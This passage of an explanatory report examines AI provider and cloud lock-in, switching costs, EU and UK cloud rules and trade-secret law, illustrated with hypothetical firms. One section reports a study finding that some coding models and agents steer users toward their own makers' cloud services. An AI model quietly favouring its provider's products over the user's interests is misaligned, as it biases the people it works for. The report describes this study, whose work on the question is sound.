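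Losing its account may be enough of a threat to a company whose claims department relies on the model. Providers can also make copying technically harder. Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that new API accounts could no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking, because distillers had used such edits to extract that thinking. Anthropic regards distillation as a safety risk, since someone could release the copied abilities without safeguards. It plans to apply the change to all users with future models. It expects this to affect a small number of customers' custom integrations, which those customers will have to partly rework even though they copied nothing.

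### How experience ties a customer to one model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyses the part of the switching cost that comes from experience. It models an established developer, a later rival and a "deployer", which is a company that adapts an AI model for its own users, as Northmoor's software vendor does.

In the first period, only the established developer offers a model. It sets a high or low fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much documentation, tooling and other technical material it provides. In the second period, the rival enters with an equally capable model at the low fee.

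Openness makes the established model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But the published material also helps the deployer adapt the rival's model later. Experience works the other way, because what the deployer's staff have learned about the first model's weaknesses is no help with the second. If both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays when

*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

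Here *Q* is how much the deployer used the established model in the first period, *k* is how strongly that experience lowers the later cost of adapting the same model, and *η* is how open the developer was.

The developer has three candidate strategies. The values behind one of the paper's charts, in which full openness is 0.55, give these results:

| Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Does the deployer stay? | Developer's total revenue |
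|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | High | 0.55 | No | 24.8 |
| Defend | High | 0.32 | Yes | 36.1 |
| Dominate | Low | 0.38 | Yes | 25.9 |

Defend is the most profitable strategy here. The developer keeps its high fee and withholds enough technical material that leaving would not be worth the trouble for the deployer. Dominate allows slightly more openness, because the low fee encourages more use and so more experience, but it gives up too much revenue in the first period. Dominate can become the best choice when learning is stronger.

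This explains how a provider keeps a customer, but not how it might exploit that customer afterwards. In the second period, the established developer has to match the rival's low fee, so a deployer that stays never pays more than it did before it was tied in. This is the opposite of hold-up, and it follows from the assumptions that the two models are equally capable and that learning is not too strong. The bound implies that if the rival's model were worse, the established developer could charge more and keep some of the advantage.

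In an extension, the deployer can apply some of its experience to the rival's model, which makes it harder for the developer to keep the deployer. It therefore matters how much experience carries over between real models. The paper suggests giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing how much it costs them to adapt it to new tasks.

### Do customers actually switch?

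The most detailed public evidence comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied business use of models through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

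On OpenRouter, no model led for long. The ten most popular models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had been available in February. The leading company also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's later passed 40%, and xAI's grew quickly after it released a coding model in August.

Much of this turnover happened without customers changing provider. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of the users came from the previous Sonnet. Successful launches by Google and xAI did not immediately reduce the use of other companies' models. In a market growing this fast, a provider's share can fall without any of its customers leaving, because new customers choose other providers.

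In *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech was surprised that older models often kept their users on a service where changing model is easy. It suggested that testing a new model may be expensive, that users may have built applications around the old one, or that the models may suit different purposes. The reason matters for bargaining because a provider could impose worse terms on a customer that stays because testing is expensive, whereas a customer that stays because the model suits it better is paying for quality.

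#### Using more than one model

Among firms in the Azure data, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of those using multiple models put more than 90% of their use on one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation.

These figures count models rather than providers. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so many of the firms with two models probably had two versions of GPT, which would not protect them if OpenAI changed its terms. Some firms may also have had a second provider outside Azure, which the study's data did not cover.

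#### Response to price

If providers were using price to hold up customers, they should have been raising prices on models that customers already used, and there was little sign of this in 2025. Weighted by use, prices changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5% for open models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. A provider could instead withdraw an old model and charge more for its successor, but successors often cost about the same.

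Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. An article of the same title in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeats this figure. Yet open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December. If Northmoor paid £1 million a year for a closed model when a comparable open one cost £100,000, it would have to believe that the closed model was worth an extra £900,000 a year in ways the benchmarks didn't measure, or that switching would be very expensive.

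Demirer and colleagues also estimate that a 10% price increase reduces use by about 11%. This estimate compares companies that host the same open model, so customers can get an identical product elsewhere, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Customers would presumably respond less to a price increase on a model with no exact substitute. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that overall demand is not very sensitive to price and that many users pay more for quality or stability. Neither study estimates how many businesses would leave Anthropic for OpenAI over a 50% price increase.

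OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service designed to make switching easy. A typical insurer would have to repeat its security review, so it probably switches less readily.

#### Market shares

The most quoted market shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 88% of businesses' API use in 2025. It put open-weight models at 11%, down from 19% the year before. Friedman, who cites these figures, explains that Menlo surveyed about 500 American decision-makers who already used AI and combined their answers with a market model. The estimates may have missed models that companies run privately.

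Revenue gives a more recent but rougher picture. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites reported revenue of about $2 billion a month for OpenAI in March 2026, and annual rates for Anthropic of $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. These figures are unaudited, and the two companies may count sales through cloud companies differently. Even so, Anthropic more than tripled its sales rate in about three months, so positions in this market can change quickly. This is somewhat reassuring for customers worried about a dominant provider, although another could become dominant just as quickly.

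### The retention dispute as a test

The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is the closest thing to a public test of a provider's bargaining power. Anthropic imposed the rule in June 2026 and offered a way to avoid it within three months, after OpenAI had promised to continue zero retention.

This is good evidence that competition can discipline a provider. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. The consultant spoke anonymously because their firm works closely with Anthropic, which makes the remark more credible. On the day it gave way, Anthropic was advertising Fable 5.1 as the world's most advanced model for coding and knowledge work, so even the lead it claimed did not let it keep the rule. It also made Fable 5.1 about 25% cheaper than Fable 5 for typical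 workloads, and presented both changes as responses to customer feedback.

Anthropic also had a weak outside option, because it couldn't easily afford to lose banks as customers. Peterson cites reports that it owes at least $518 billion for computing infrastructure over about a decade, that it must pay roughly 80% of this whether or not it uses the capacity, and that many of its large customers have no long-term contract.

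But the dispute was a mild test. Customers could keep using older models on the old terms, so Anthropic did not threaten anything they had already built. Losing access to the newest models was unpleasant, but it was not hold-up in the full sense. The pressure would have grown over time, because Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* extended the rule to future models with similar capabilities.

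The term was also fairly easy for Anthropic to give up, because it could still look for misuse while customers held the records. A provider that made money from a term, or used the data to improve its models, would have had more reason to resist.

Customers didn't get everything back either. In August, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the planned replacement would still require a copy of the prompts, only in a different place. The report that enterprises could keep the records on their own servers came only in late November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). An insurer of Northmoor's size would have had to hope that its interests matched those of the large banks that helped with the design.

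### If one provider pulls ahead

Customers would have much less protection if the best alternative were much worse. Suppose the provider's model still saves Northmoor £3 million a year, but the alternative saves only £2 million instead of £2.8 million. With the same £600,000 switching cost, the most the provider can take over two years rises from £1 million to £2.6 million. The provider could more than double its price. Northmoor would also now agree to let the provider train on the corrections, even if Northmoor expected to lose £1.5 million by doing so.

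Such a lead would give the provider more power over some customers than others. Demirer and colleagues found that most use goes to models well below the best available. Programmers chose the most capable models on average, while people who wanted translations were content with much weaker ones. So Draftwell, whose engineers need a model that can navigate a large program, would be more exposed than a company that uses AI to draft letters.

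Customers could also lose their outside option if the leading providers adopted the same term, even with no provider ahead of the others. OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer something different in August. If it had decided that it needed 30 days of prompts too, or if a government had required them, a bank that left Anthropic would have faced the same rule at OpenAI.

Investors seem to expect providers to have considerable power over prices eventually. Peterson calculates that, on favourable assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined annual revenue of $733 billion in ten years to justify their valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion by selling access to models alone. That is about ten times the rate they reported in spring 2026. They would also have to keep 40% of their revenue as cash after paying for new models and machines, which would be difficult if customers could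 leave over any price increase. But investors may be wrong, or counting on other income, such as royalties on drugs that the models help to discover.

Some companies are already preparing by spreading their work over several models, including open ones they run themselves. Rob Gregory, the chief information security officer at the cybersecurity firm Optiv, told Forlini that this means "trading control for responsibility", because the company takes on work the provider used to do. Northmoor could take a cheaper precaution by keeping its own tests and getting a second provider through its security review before it needs one. That might cut its switching cost from £600,000 to £200,000, but it would not narrow the quality gap, which depends on whether anyone else can build a model as good.

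## Dependence on cloud and chip suppliers

A second provider protects Northmoor less if both models run on the same cloud. Kahn says most large enterprises get their models through a cloud company. If Northmoor runs its claims tool on Microsoft Azure and buys its model there too, it could replace OpenAI's model with Anthropic's, but its claims files, security settings and most of its bill would stay with Microsoft.

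*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) warns that several models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, so a few firms can control the infrastructure even when customers have many products to choose from. A backup model is little help when it runs on the same cloud and that cloud fails. In November 2026, a global Microsoft outage disrupted healthcare, schools and policing over three days, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026).

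### What ties a firm to its cloud

Northmoor keeps its claims files on Azure so that the tool can search them quickly. Copying them elsewhere would not cost much. Cloud companies charge an "egress fee" for data that leaves their network. At nine cents a gigabyte, a common list price, moving 50 terabytes would cost about $4,500. In 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered to waive the fee for customers that were leaving. The fee matters more to AI developers, because one with ten petabytes of training data would pay $500,000 even at five cents a gigabyte.

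The security settings would take more work because each cloud has its own system for controlling which employees and programs can open which records. Northmoor would have to rewrite its rules for the new system and check, for example, that a trainee handler could not read the fraud team's files. Its engineers would also have to replace any service that exists only on the old cloud, such as a database with its own commands.

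Chips matter mainly to firms that train or run models themselves. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, Nvidia's CUDA software platform works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's. Many clouds rent out Nvidia's chips, but at the time of the report Amazon and Google offered the chips they designed only through their own clouds. A firm that relied on those chips would have had to change chip and cloud together.

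Leaving a spending commitment early can cost more than any of this. The FTC's staff calculated from Google's public price list that customers could get about 56% off certain machines with AI chips by committing for three years. Suppose Draftwell rents such machines to train its own small model, at a list price of $1 million a year. With the discount it pays $440,000 a year, but it owes all three years even if it leaves early.

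| Draftwell uses the machines for | Total cost without a commitment | Total cost with a three-year commitment |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $1 million | $1.32 million |
| Two years | $2 million | $1.32 million |
| Three years | $3 million | $1.32 million |

The commitment pays off if Draftwell needs the machines for more than about 16 months. But once Draftwell has signed, another cloud will find it very hard to win its business. After a year Draftwell still owes $880,000, so switching even to a rival that charges a third of the list price would add about $667,000 to Draftwell's costs over the remaining two years.

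Discounts on general cloud spending can be far smaller. The FTC cites an industry guide that gave 6% as a reasonable discount for a customer that commits to spend $1 million a year with Amazon.

A spending commitment can also influence which model a firm buys. If Northmoor has promised to spend £5 million with Microsoft and looks likely to fall short, buying a model through Azure may cost it nothing extra, provided the purchase counts towards the total. Buying the same model directly from the provider would be a new expense. Free credits have a similar effect on startups, which can spend them on only one cloud and have built their products there by the time the credits run out.

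### How providers depend on the clouds

OpenAI and Anthropic need far more computing than their customers do, and they have got much of it from companies that also invest in them. The FTC's staff studied three of these partnerships, using confidential documents that the companies had to supply. The staff also collected the publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Investment in the provider | Provider's commitment to buy cloud services |
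|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment linked to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returns to the investor as revenue, which the staff called "circular spending". One cloud company reasoned that it had little to lose, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

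Leaving a cloud supplier can be slow even for an AI provider with excellent engineers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

The FTC also found that cloud companies were learning from the AI providers, much as the providers' customers fear that providers learn from them. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner's own API had and looked at weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. An internal document described such partnerships as a "bridge" until the company's own model was competitive.

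The partnerships gave the cloud companies access to much of this information, so this was not a leak. It is good evidence that a company with few alternatives may agree to share know-how with a supplier that competes with it. The staff noted that cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic. Northmoor might have to accept similar terms if only one model could do its work, though it would have less to offer in return.

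The report does not identify which company did what, because the staff had to protect confidential information. It does not conclude whether anyone broke the law. Two commissioners dissented in part, in Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025). The report's documents end in September 2024, and the partnerships have changed considerably since then.

#### What has changed since the FTC's report

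Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when their partnership began. In October 2025 they revised their agreement, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. When they revised it again on 27 April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Microsoft kept a 27% stake, a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030.

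OpenAI (2026) says Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner". According to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), OpenAI's products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot or will not provide what they need. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google by then.

OpenAI can now use and sell through more clouds, but it has committed to pay them much more money. Anthropic's commitments have also grown. The FTC counted at least $7 billion to Amazon and Google, while Peterson cites a total of at least $518 billion. A provider with several suppliers can use the competition between them to negotiate a new contract, but not to get out of payments it has already promised.

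### How a shortage or a contract reaches the customer

Northmoor never sees the contract between its provider and a cloud company, but that contract can limit where Northmoor can buy a model. Before April 2026, an insurer on Amazon's cloud that wanted OpenAI's leading models generally had to buy them directly from OpenAI or open an account with Azure. Either way, it had another supplier to review. CIO Dive reported that the new agreement removed a significant barrier for OpenAI. The agreement also helped customers that did not want a second cloud.

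During a shortage, cloud companies decide which customers get AI chips. In late 2023, AI developers reported waiting months to rent them on the major clouds. One said it was "literally not possible" to access AI servers without an existing contract or advance payment. A cloud company wrote internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. Another internal document described startups that needed chips for short periods but couldn't get them because they couldn't commit to long deals.

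Northmoor would probably experience a shortage as a usage limit. Providers and cloud companies cap how many tokens a customer can process per minute. Northmoor would stay well below its cap on most days, but after a big storm, when thousands of policyholders report flooded kitchens within two days, the tool might start returning errors. Northmoor could reserve extra capacity in advance, but it might have to pay for a full year of capacity that it would use for only two weeks.

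A shortage can also raise prices, either openly or through smaller discounts. A surplus would lower them, and the providers' long contracts could deepen the cuts. Anthropic reportedly owes about 80% of the cost of machines even when they are idle, so it would gain from any customer that paid more than the remaining 20%. It could not keep selling at that price for long, however, because it would still have to cover the other 80%.

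### Do models favour their makers' services?

Coding agents can tie a company to a cloud provider without anyone there choosing it. If a Draftwell engineer asks for a program that stores drawings online but doesn't name a storage service, the model has to choose one, and Google's model might use Google's service.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this on ten models linked to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba. They used 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files, converting speech to text and passing messages between programs. Several companies offered comparable services for each scenario. The researchers counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's own because the two companies are closely connected.

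A model might choose Amazon simply because Amazon is popular, so the researchers also tested three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known links to the companies whose services they were comparing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, chose Google's services in 47.0% of its direct answers, 18.8 percentage points more than the three comparison models, which chose them 28.2% of the time on average.

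In the direct test, each model wrote a single piece of code without tools. In the agent test, models worked in steps to produce a ten-file program. Three of the ten linked models took only the direct test.

| Model | Chose its own side, direct | Difference from comparison models | Chose its own side, as agent | Difference from comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 47.0% | +18.8 | 71.4% | +39.2 |
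| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 23.8% | −4.5 | 48.5% | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 37.9% | +12.2 | 53.1% | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | 11.8% | −13.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 35.1% | +7.9 | 38.1% | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 27.7% | +0.5 | 26.8% | +6.9 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | 3.2% | +2.9 | 4.0% | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | 2.8% | +2.6 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | 3.3% | +3.1 | – | – |
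| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.2% | 0.0 | 4.4% | +3.3 |

Four models did not favour their own side in the direct test. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus did not differ measurably from the comparison models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose their own company's services less often than those models did. Nova-2 Lite used Google's services almost four times as often as Amazon's.

All seven models in the agent test showed some preference, though the differences need careful interpretation. GPT-5.4's score was higher as an agent than in direct answers, even though it chose Microsoft's or OpenAI's services slightly less often. The score rose because the comparison models chose those services much less often as agents. Qwen's small preference disappeared with a different agent program.

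The first choice also affected later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google for the first file, it used Google for about 90% of the work in later files that had no technical need to match. The comparison models did so about 45% of the time in similar cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly more often than that. If Draftwell lets an agent choose its storage service, its translation and search features may end up depending on the same company.

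Draftwell can prevent most of this by telling the agent which services to use. When the researchers gave four of the models a list of options that left out their own side's services, the models used those services in only 0.7% of cases when acting as agents. The order of the list also mattered, with agents choosing their own side's services 67.3% of the time when those came first and 30.2% when they came last.

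Catal and colleagues did not investigate why the preferences arise, and they warn against treating them as evidence of intent. The preferences may arise simply because a company trains its models on more of its own documentation. The researchers did not test any of Anthropic's models, and the companies whose models they did test have since released newer ones. They also did not measure how much money or time anyone lost because of the models' choices. An engineer can replace a storage service in an afternoon when the program is new, but the change may take months once the service holds thousands of customers' drawings.

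When the researchers separated OpenAI's services from Microsoft's, OpenAI's two models leaned towards different companies. As an agent, GPT-5.4 Mini favored OpenAI's services by 15.0 points and Azure by 3.2. GPT-5.4 favored Azure by 4.6 points and OpenAI's services by 2.3. Each model's smaller preference could be due to chance.

### Rules on changing cloud

#### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch suppliers since September 2025. A supplier can't require more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must let customers take their data, but it can hold back its own trade secrets, which probably include the weights of a closed model that a customer paid to fine-tune.

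Until 12 January 2027, suppliers can charge for switching only what it costs them, and after that date they can't charge for it at all. These limits cover egress fees but not penalties for ending a contract early, which the law excludes from its definition of switching charges. In the worked example, Draftwell would save a few thousand dollars in egress fees but could still face a bill for the $880,000. The ban on fees also doesn't reduce the work of rebuilding software for another cloud, which GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) calls the hard part.

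#### The British inquiry

If Northmoor is British, it has to rely on the Competition and Markets Authority, which finished an inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. The authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. It criticised technical barriers and the fees charged for moving data out of a cloud, and said Microsoft's licensing terms made some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds.

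The inquiry recommended that the authority prioritise investigating in early 2026 whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status", a designation that would allow the authority to write specific rules for each company. The inquiry imposed no remedies itself, and its recommendation alone gave Northmoor no new right to switch.

#### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their users. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the law, the first cloud services it has covered (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The designation does not include Google's cloud, the third largest.

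The Commission normally relies on figures such as turnover and number of users to designate gatekeepers. Kirkwood explains that cloud companies had avoided designation partly because they sell mostly through enterprise contracts, which make individual users hard to count. In November 2025 the Commission therefore opened investigations that also considered factors such as switching costs. Data Governance Signal reports in *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* that the Commission found that proprietary technical features make it difficult for customers to leave AWS and Azure. The Commission also concluded that large investments in AI reinforce the two companies' position.

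Amazon and Microsoft will have to provide continuous, real-time access to data that users want to move. They also can't restrict users from switching between software services offered through their clouds, which might help a firm on Azure that wants to use another company's AI tools. The two companies have six months to comply and can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they don't.

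It is unclear how much customers will gain. Kirkwood points out that few of the law's other provisions were written with cloud services in mind, and a third investigation, into whether the law can deal with such services effectively, is still open.

### Does Nadella's remedy move the lock-in to the cloud?

Nadella tells companies to build "proprietary learning environments" in the cloud (Fortune, 2026), and Microsoft hopes to host them. In a Stratechery interview, he described turning Microsoft's platform into one where every company can build its own "hill-climbing machine", a system that keeps improving at the company's work.

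ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, objected to an earlier version of this advice, arguing that if companies can easily switch models, more of the value will go to whoever supplies the computing and the tools for working with company data. Microsoft sells both through Azure. Forkast similarly suggests that the remedy may be "a different flavor of vendor lock-in".

The objection is serious because cloud companies keep their positions much longer than model providers do. On OpenRouter, the leading model provider changed within months in 2025. Amazon and Microsoft have led the cloud market for nearly two decades, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). A company that followed Nadella's advice could end up relying less on model providers, which compete fiercely, but more on a cloud company that rarely loses customers.

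Whether this would leave Northmoor worse off depends on how it builds its learning environment. Suppose the project cuts the cost of changing AI provider from £600,000 to £200,000. If Northmoor used tools that exist only on Azure, and they made leaving Azure £400,000 more expensive, it would have shifted its dependence from the provider to Microsoft and gained no bargaining power overall. If it kept its forty thousand corrections and its tests in ordinary files, and used software that also runs on other clouds, leaving Azure might cost only £50,000 more.

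If Northmoor left its records of corrections with the model provider, it would have to move them whenever it changed models, which it is likely to do more often than it changes clouds. Its claims files are already on Azure, so keeping the corrections there too adds less to its dependence than choosing Azure did.

A company that moves its records to a cloud still has to worry about who learns from them. Microsoft promises not to train its base models on Azure customers' prompts, but it also develops models and sells Copilot. The FTC found that at least one cloud company tracks how often customers use its own models rather than other companies' and uses that data to make business decisions. Under Nadella's plan, Northmoor's AI provider might learn less about Northmoor, but Microsoft could learn more about which models Northmoor uses and how much.

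Northmoor can test how dependent it would be before it has to negotiate by copying last month's corrections and tests to another cloud and trying to get the claims tool working there. Microsoft would have little power to impose worse terms if the move took a fortnight, but if it took a year, being able to change models would not protect Northmoor from a price increase on Azure.

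## What trade-secret, data-protection and competition law protect

If a provider misused Northmoor's claims files, Northmoor would need a legal remedy as well as a way to leave. It might first consider suing for breach of contract, but its software vendor may be the one that has the contract with the provider, and a court would normally award only the losses the breach caused. Three other bodies of law might help. Trade-secret law protects a company's valuable secrets, data-protection law protects the people its files describe, and competition law limits what a powerful supplier can do.

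### What counts as a trade secret

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets the test for a trade secret in American federal law. Almost any business or technical information can qualify, including methods, code and compilations. Its owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU and Britain use a similar test.

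Draftwell's one original algorithm would probably qualify as a trade secret. Only Draftwell's engineers can open the file, and a rival would pay for what is in it. Northmoor's skill at dating water damage is less certain to qualify, because experienced handlers at other insurers may have it too.

A company misappropriates a trade secret, even one it didn't steal, if it uses the secret without consent while having reason to know that it acquired the secret under a duty to limit its use. Providers have such a duty under their business contracts, so training a general model on Draftwell's algorithm could be misappropriation as well as a breach of contract.

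The definition also covers a secret obtained through someone who owed the owner such a duty. That could help Northmoor, which can't enforce OpenAI's contract with the vendor. If the vendor had promised Northmoor confidentiality, and the provider had reason to know this, Northmoor might be able to sue the provider directly. A rival insurer that rented the resulting model would probably not be liable, because it would have no reason to suspect where the model's skill came from.

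Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering and independent derivation. A provider could therefore buy Draftwell's software and take it apart, or have its own experts work out how to date a water stain.

If Draftwell won its case, the court could order the provider to stop using the algorithm. Under the United States Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, it could also award Draftwell its losses plus any further gain the provider made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the provider acted wilfully and maliciously, the court could add as much as twice that sum, so a $10 million award could become $30 million.

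### Does sending a secret to a model destroy it?

Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, sued OpenAI for taking "protocols and frameworks" she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. She said OpenAI had turned them into products such as ChatGPT Agent. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed her claim (*Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*) without considering whether OpenAI had used her ideas. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, she had lost any trade-secret right in them by sharing them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential.

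Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. The court answered that she could own an idea without having kept it secret. She also argued that the terms were coercive, but the court held that this made no difference, because she had disclosed the ideas whether or not the terms bound her.

This was a weak case, and the court did not consider whether opting out of training would have helped. But its reasoning would apply to any firm that used a consumer account for its secrets. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to Draftwell's business account, because the provider has agreed to treat what Draftwell sends as confidential. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* draws the same distinction, as does Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), which recommends terms that ban training, restrict human review and give the customer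 rights to delete and audit. Both law firms sell advice on such contracts, but their reading fits what the court wrote.

An earlier appeal also supports this. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a software company proceed with its claim because the company had made its employees sign confidentiality agreements, which could count as reasonable measures depending on the secret and its context.

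#### Rulings on chats in lawsuits

Other American judges have disagreed about whether people can expect their AI chats to stay confidential, though in disputes over evidence rather than trade secrets. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a man charged with fraud had used Claude to prepare reports on his own defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and he claimed attorney-client privilege over them. Judge Rakoff rejected the claim, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.

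Six weeks later, Dominguez Braswell (2026) was more generous in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, letting a man suing his former employer keep his AI-assisted preparation for the case from the other side, although he had to name the tool. The judge reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that nobody thinks Gmail users have given up all confidentiality. A Texas judge agreed in June and rejected Rakoff's reasoning, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

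The Colorado and Texas rulings should give Draftwell little reassurance about its trade secrets, because they concern "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. Work product usually loses its protection only if it reaches the opponent or becomes much more likely to, but a company can lose a trade secret by giving it to anyone who is free to use it.

The Colorado order is more useful as a checklist. It bars both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids storing or using the material to train or improve its model, forbids passing it on except where the service requires it, and requires the provider to delete it on request. Even a business account might fail the deletion requirement if the provider reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for two years. Trade-secret law requires only reasonable measures, so a contract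 that doesn't meet the order's conditions could still be enough to protect a secret. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* reports that the judge in a Kansas case barred the parties from putting any documents they had received from each other into public AI tools.

#### When an employee pastes a secret by mistake

Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), by Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester of the law firm Venable, cites a survey in which about four in ten employees admitted to entering sensitive work information into AI tools without permission. If a Northmoor handler pasted the fraud team's guidelines into a personal chatbot account, Northmoor could argue that the handler had no authority to give them away. A court would then ask what Northmoor had done to prevent the disclosure. A written ban would help,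 as would an approved tool that made the personal account unnecessary.

Northmoor should also write to the provider at once. Under federal law, misappropriation includes using a secret after learning that it was received by accident or mistake, but only if the recipient learned this before materially changing its position. A letter might therefore stop the provider from using the guidelines if it arrives before the provider trains on them, but it might be useless a year later. Pierce and Phemester also recommend prompt notice, but warn that it rarely restores confidentiality once information has spread.

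Draftwell could also lose trade-secret protection for its algorithm if a model trained on the algorithm began revealing it to anyone who asked. A rival could then argue that the algorithm was "readily ascertainable" and no longer a secret. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (April 2026) found no reported decision that directly addressed this argument.

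### Why know-how is hard to name

A company that sues over a trade secret has to say exactly what the secret is. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case brought by Sysco Machinery, whose description was so broad that the court said it suggested "nearly Sysco's entire business is a trade secret". If Northmoor claimed a month or so of its prompts as a trade secret, it would risk dismissal for the same reason.

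Courts differ on when the company must describe its trade secrets precisely. The Fourth Circuit requires it in the opening complaint. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2025 that a company suing under federal law can usually wait until after discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. The timing matters a great deal to Northmoor, which can't know before discovery which of its material the provider used. But many judges still demand a description before discovery starts, according to Foley Hoag, and California's own trade-secret law requires one.

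Even the more patient courts eventually reject vague trade-secret claims. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Appellate Courts Continue to Require That Trade Secrets Be Defined* (2026) describes how Applied Predictive Technologies lost in January 2026. It had submitted hundreds of exhibits and called some of its secrets compilations, but it had not explained what each compilation was or why secrecy made it valuable. The court refused to search the exhibits for an answer. Another company, Coda, won a $64 million jury verdict against the tyre maker Goodyear, but the judge set it aside, partly because Coda had not defined some of its secrets well enough.

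In a 2023 appeal that Foley Hoag describes, TriZetto successfully identified 104 secrets by having witnesses connect each one to particular documents and source code. Draftwell could do the same for its algorithm. Northmoor could identify its file of forty thousand corrections, sorted by type of damage, as a compilation. That would work well against somebody who copied the file, but if a provider's model had merely become better at assessing floors, Northmoor would still have to connect the improvement to the file.

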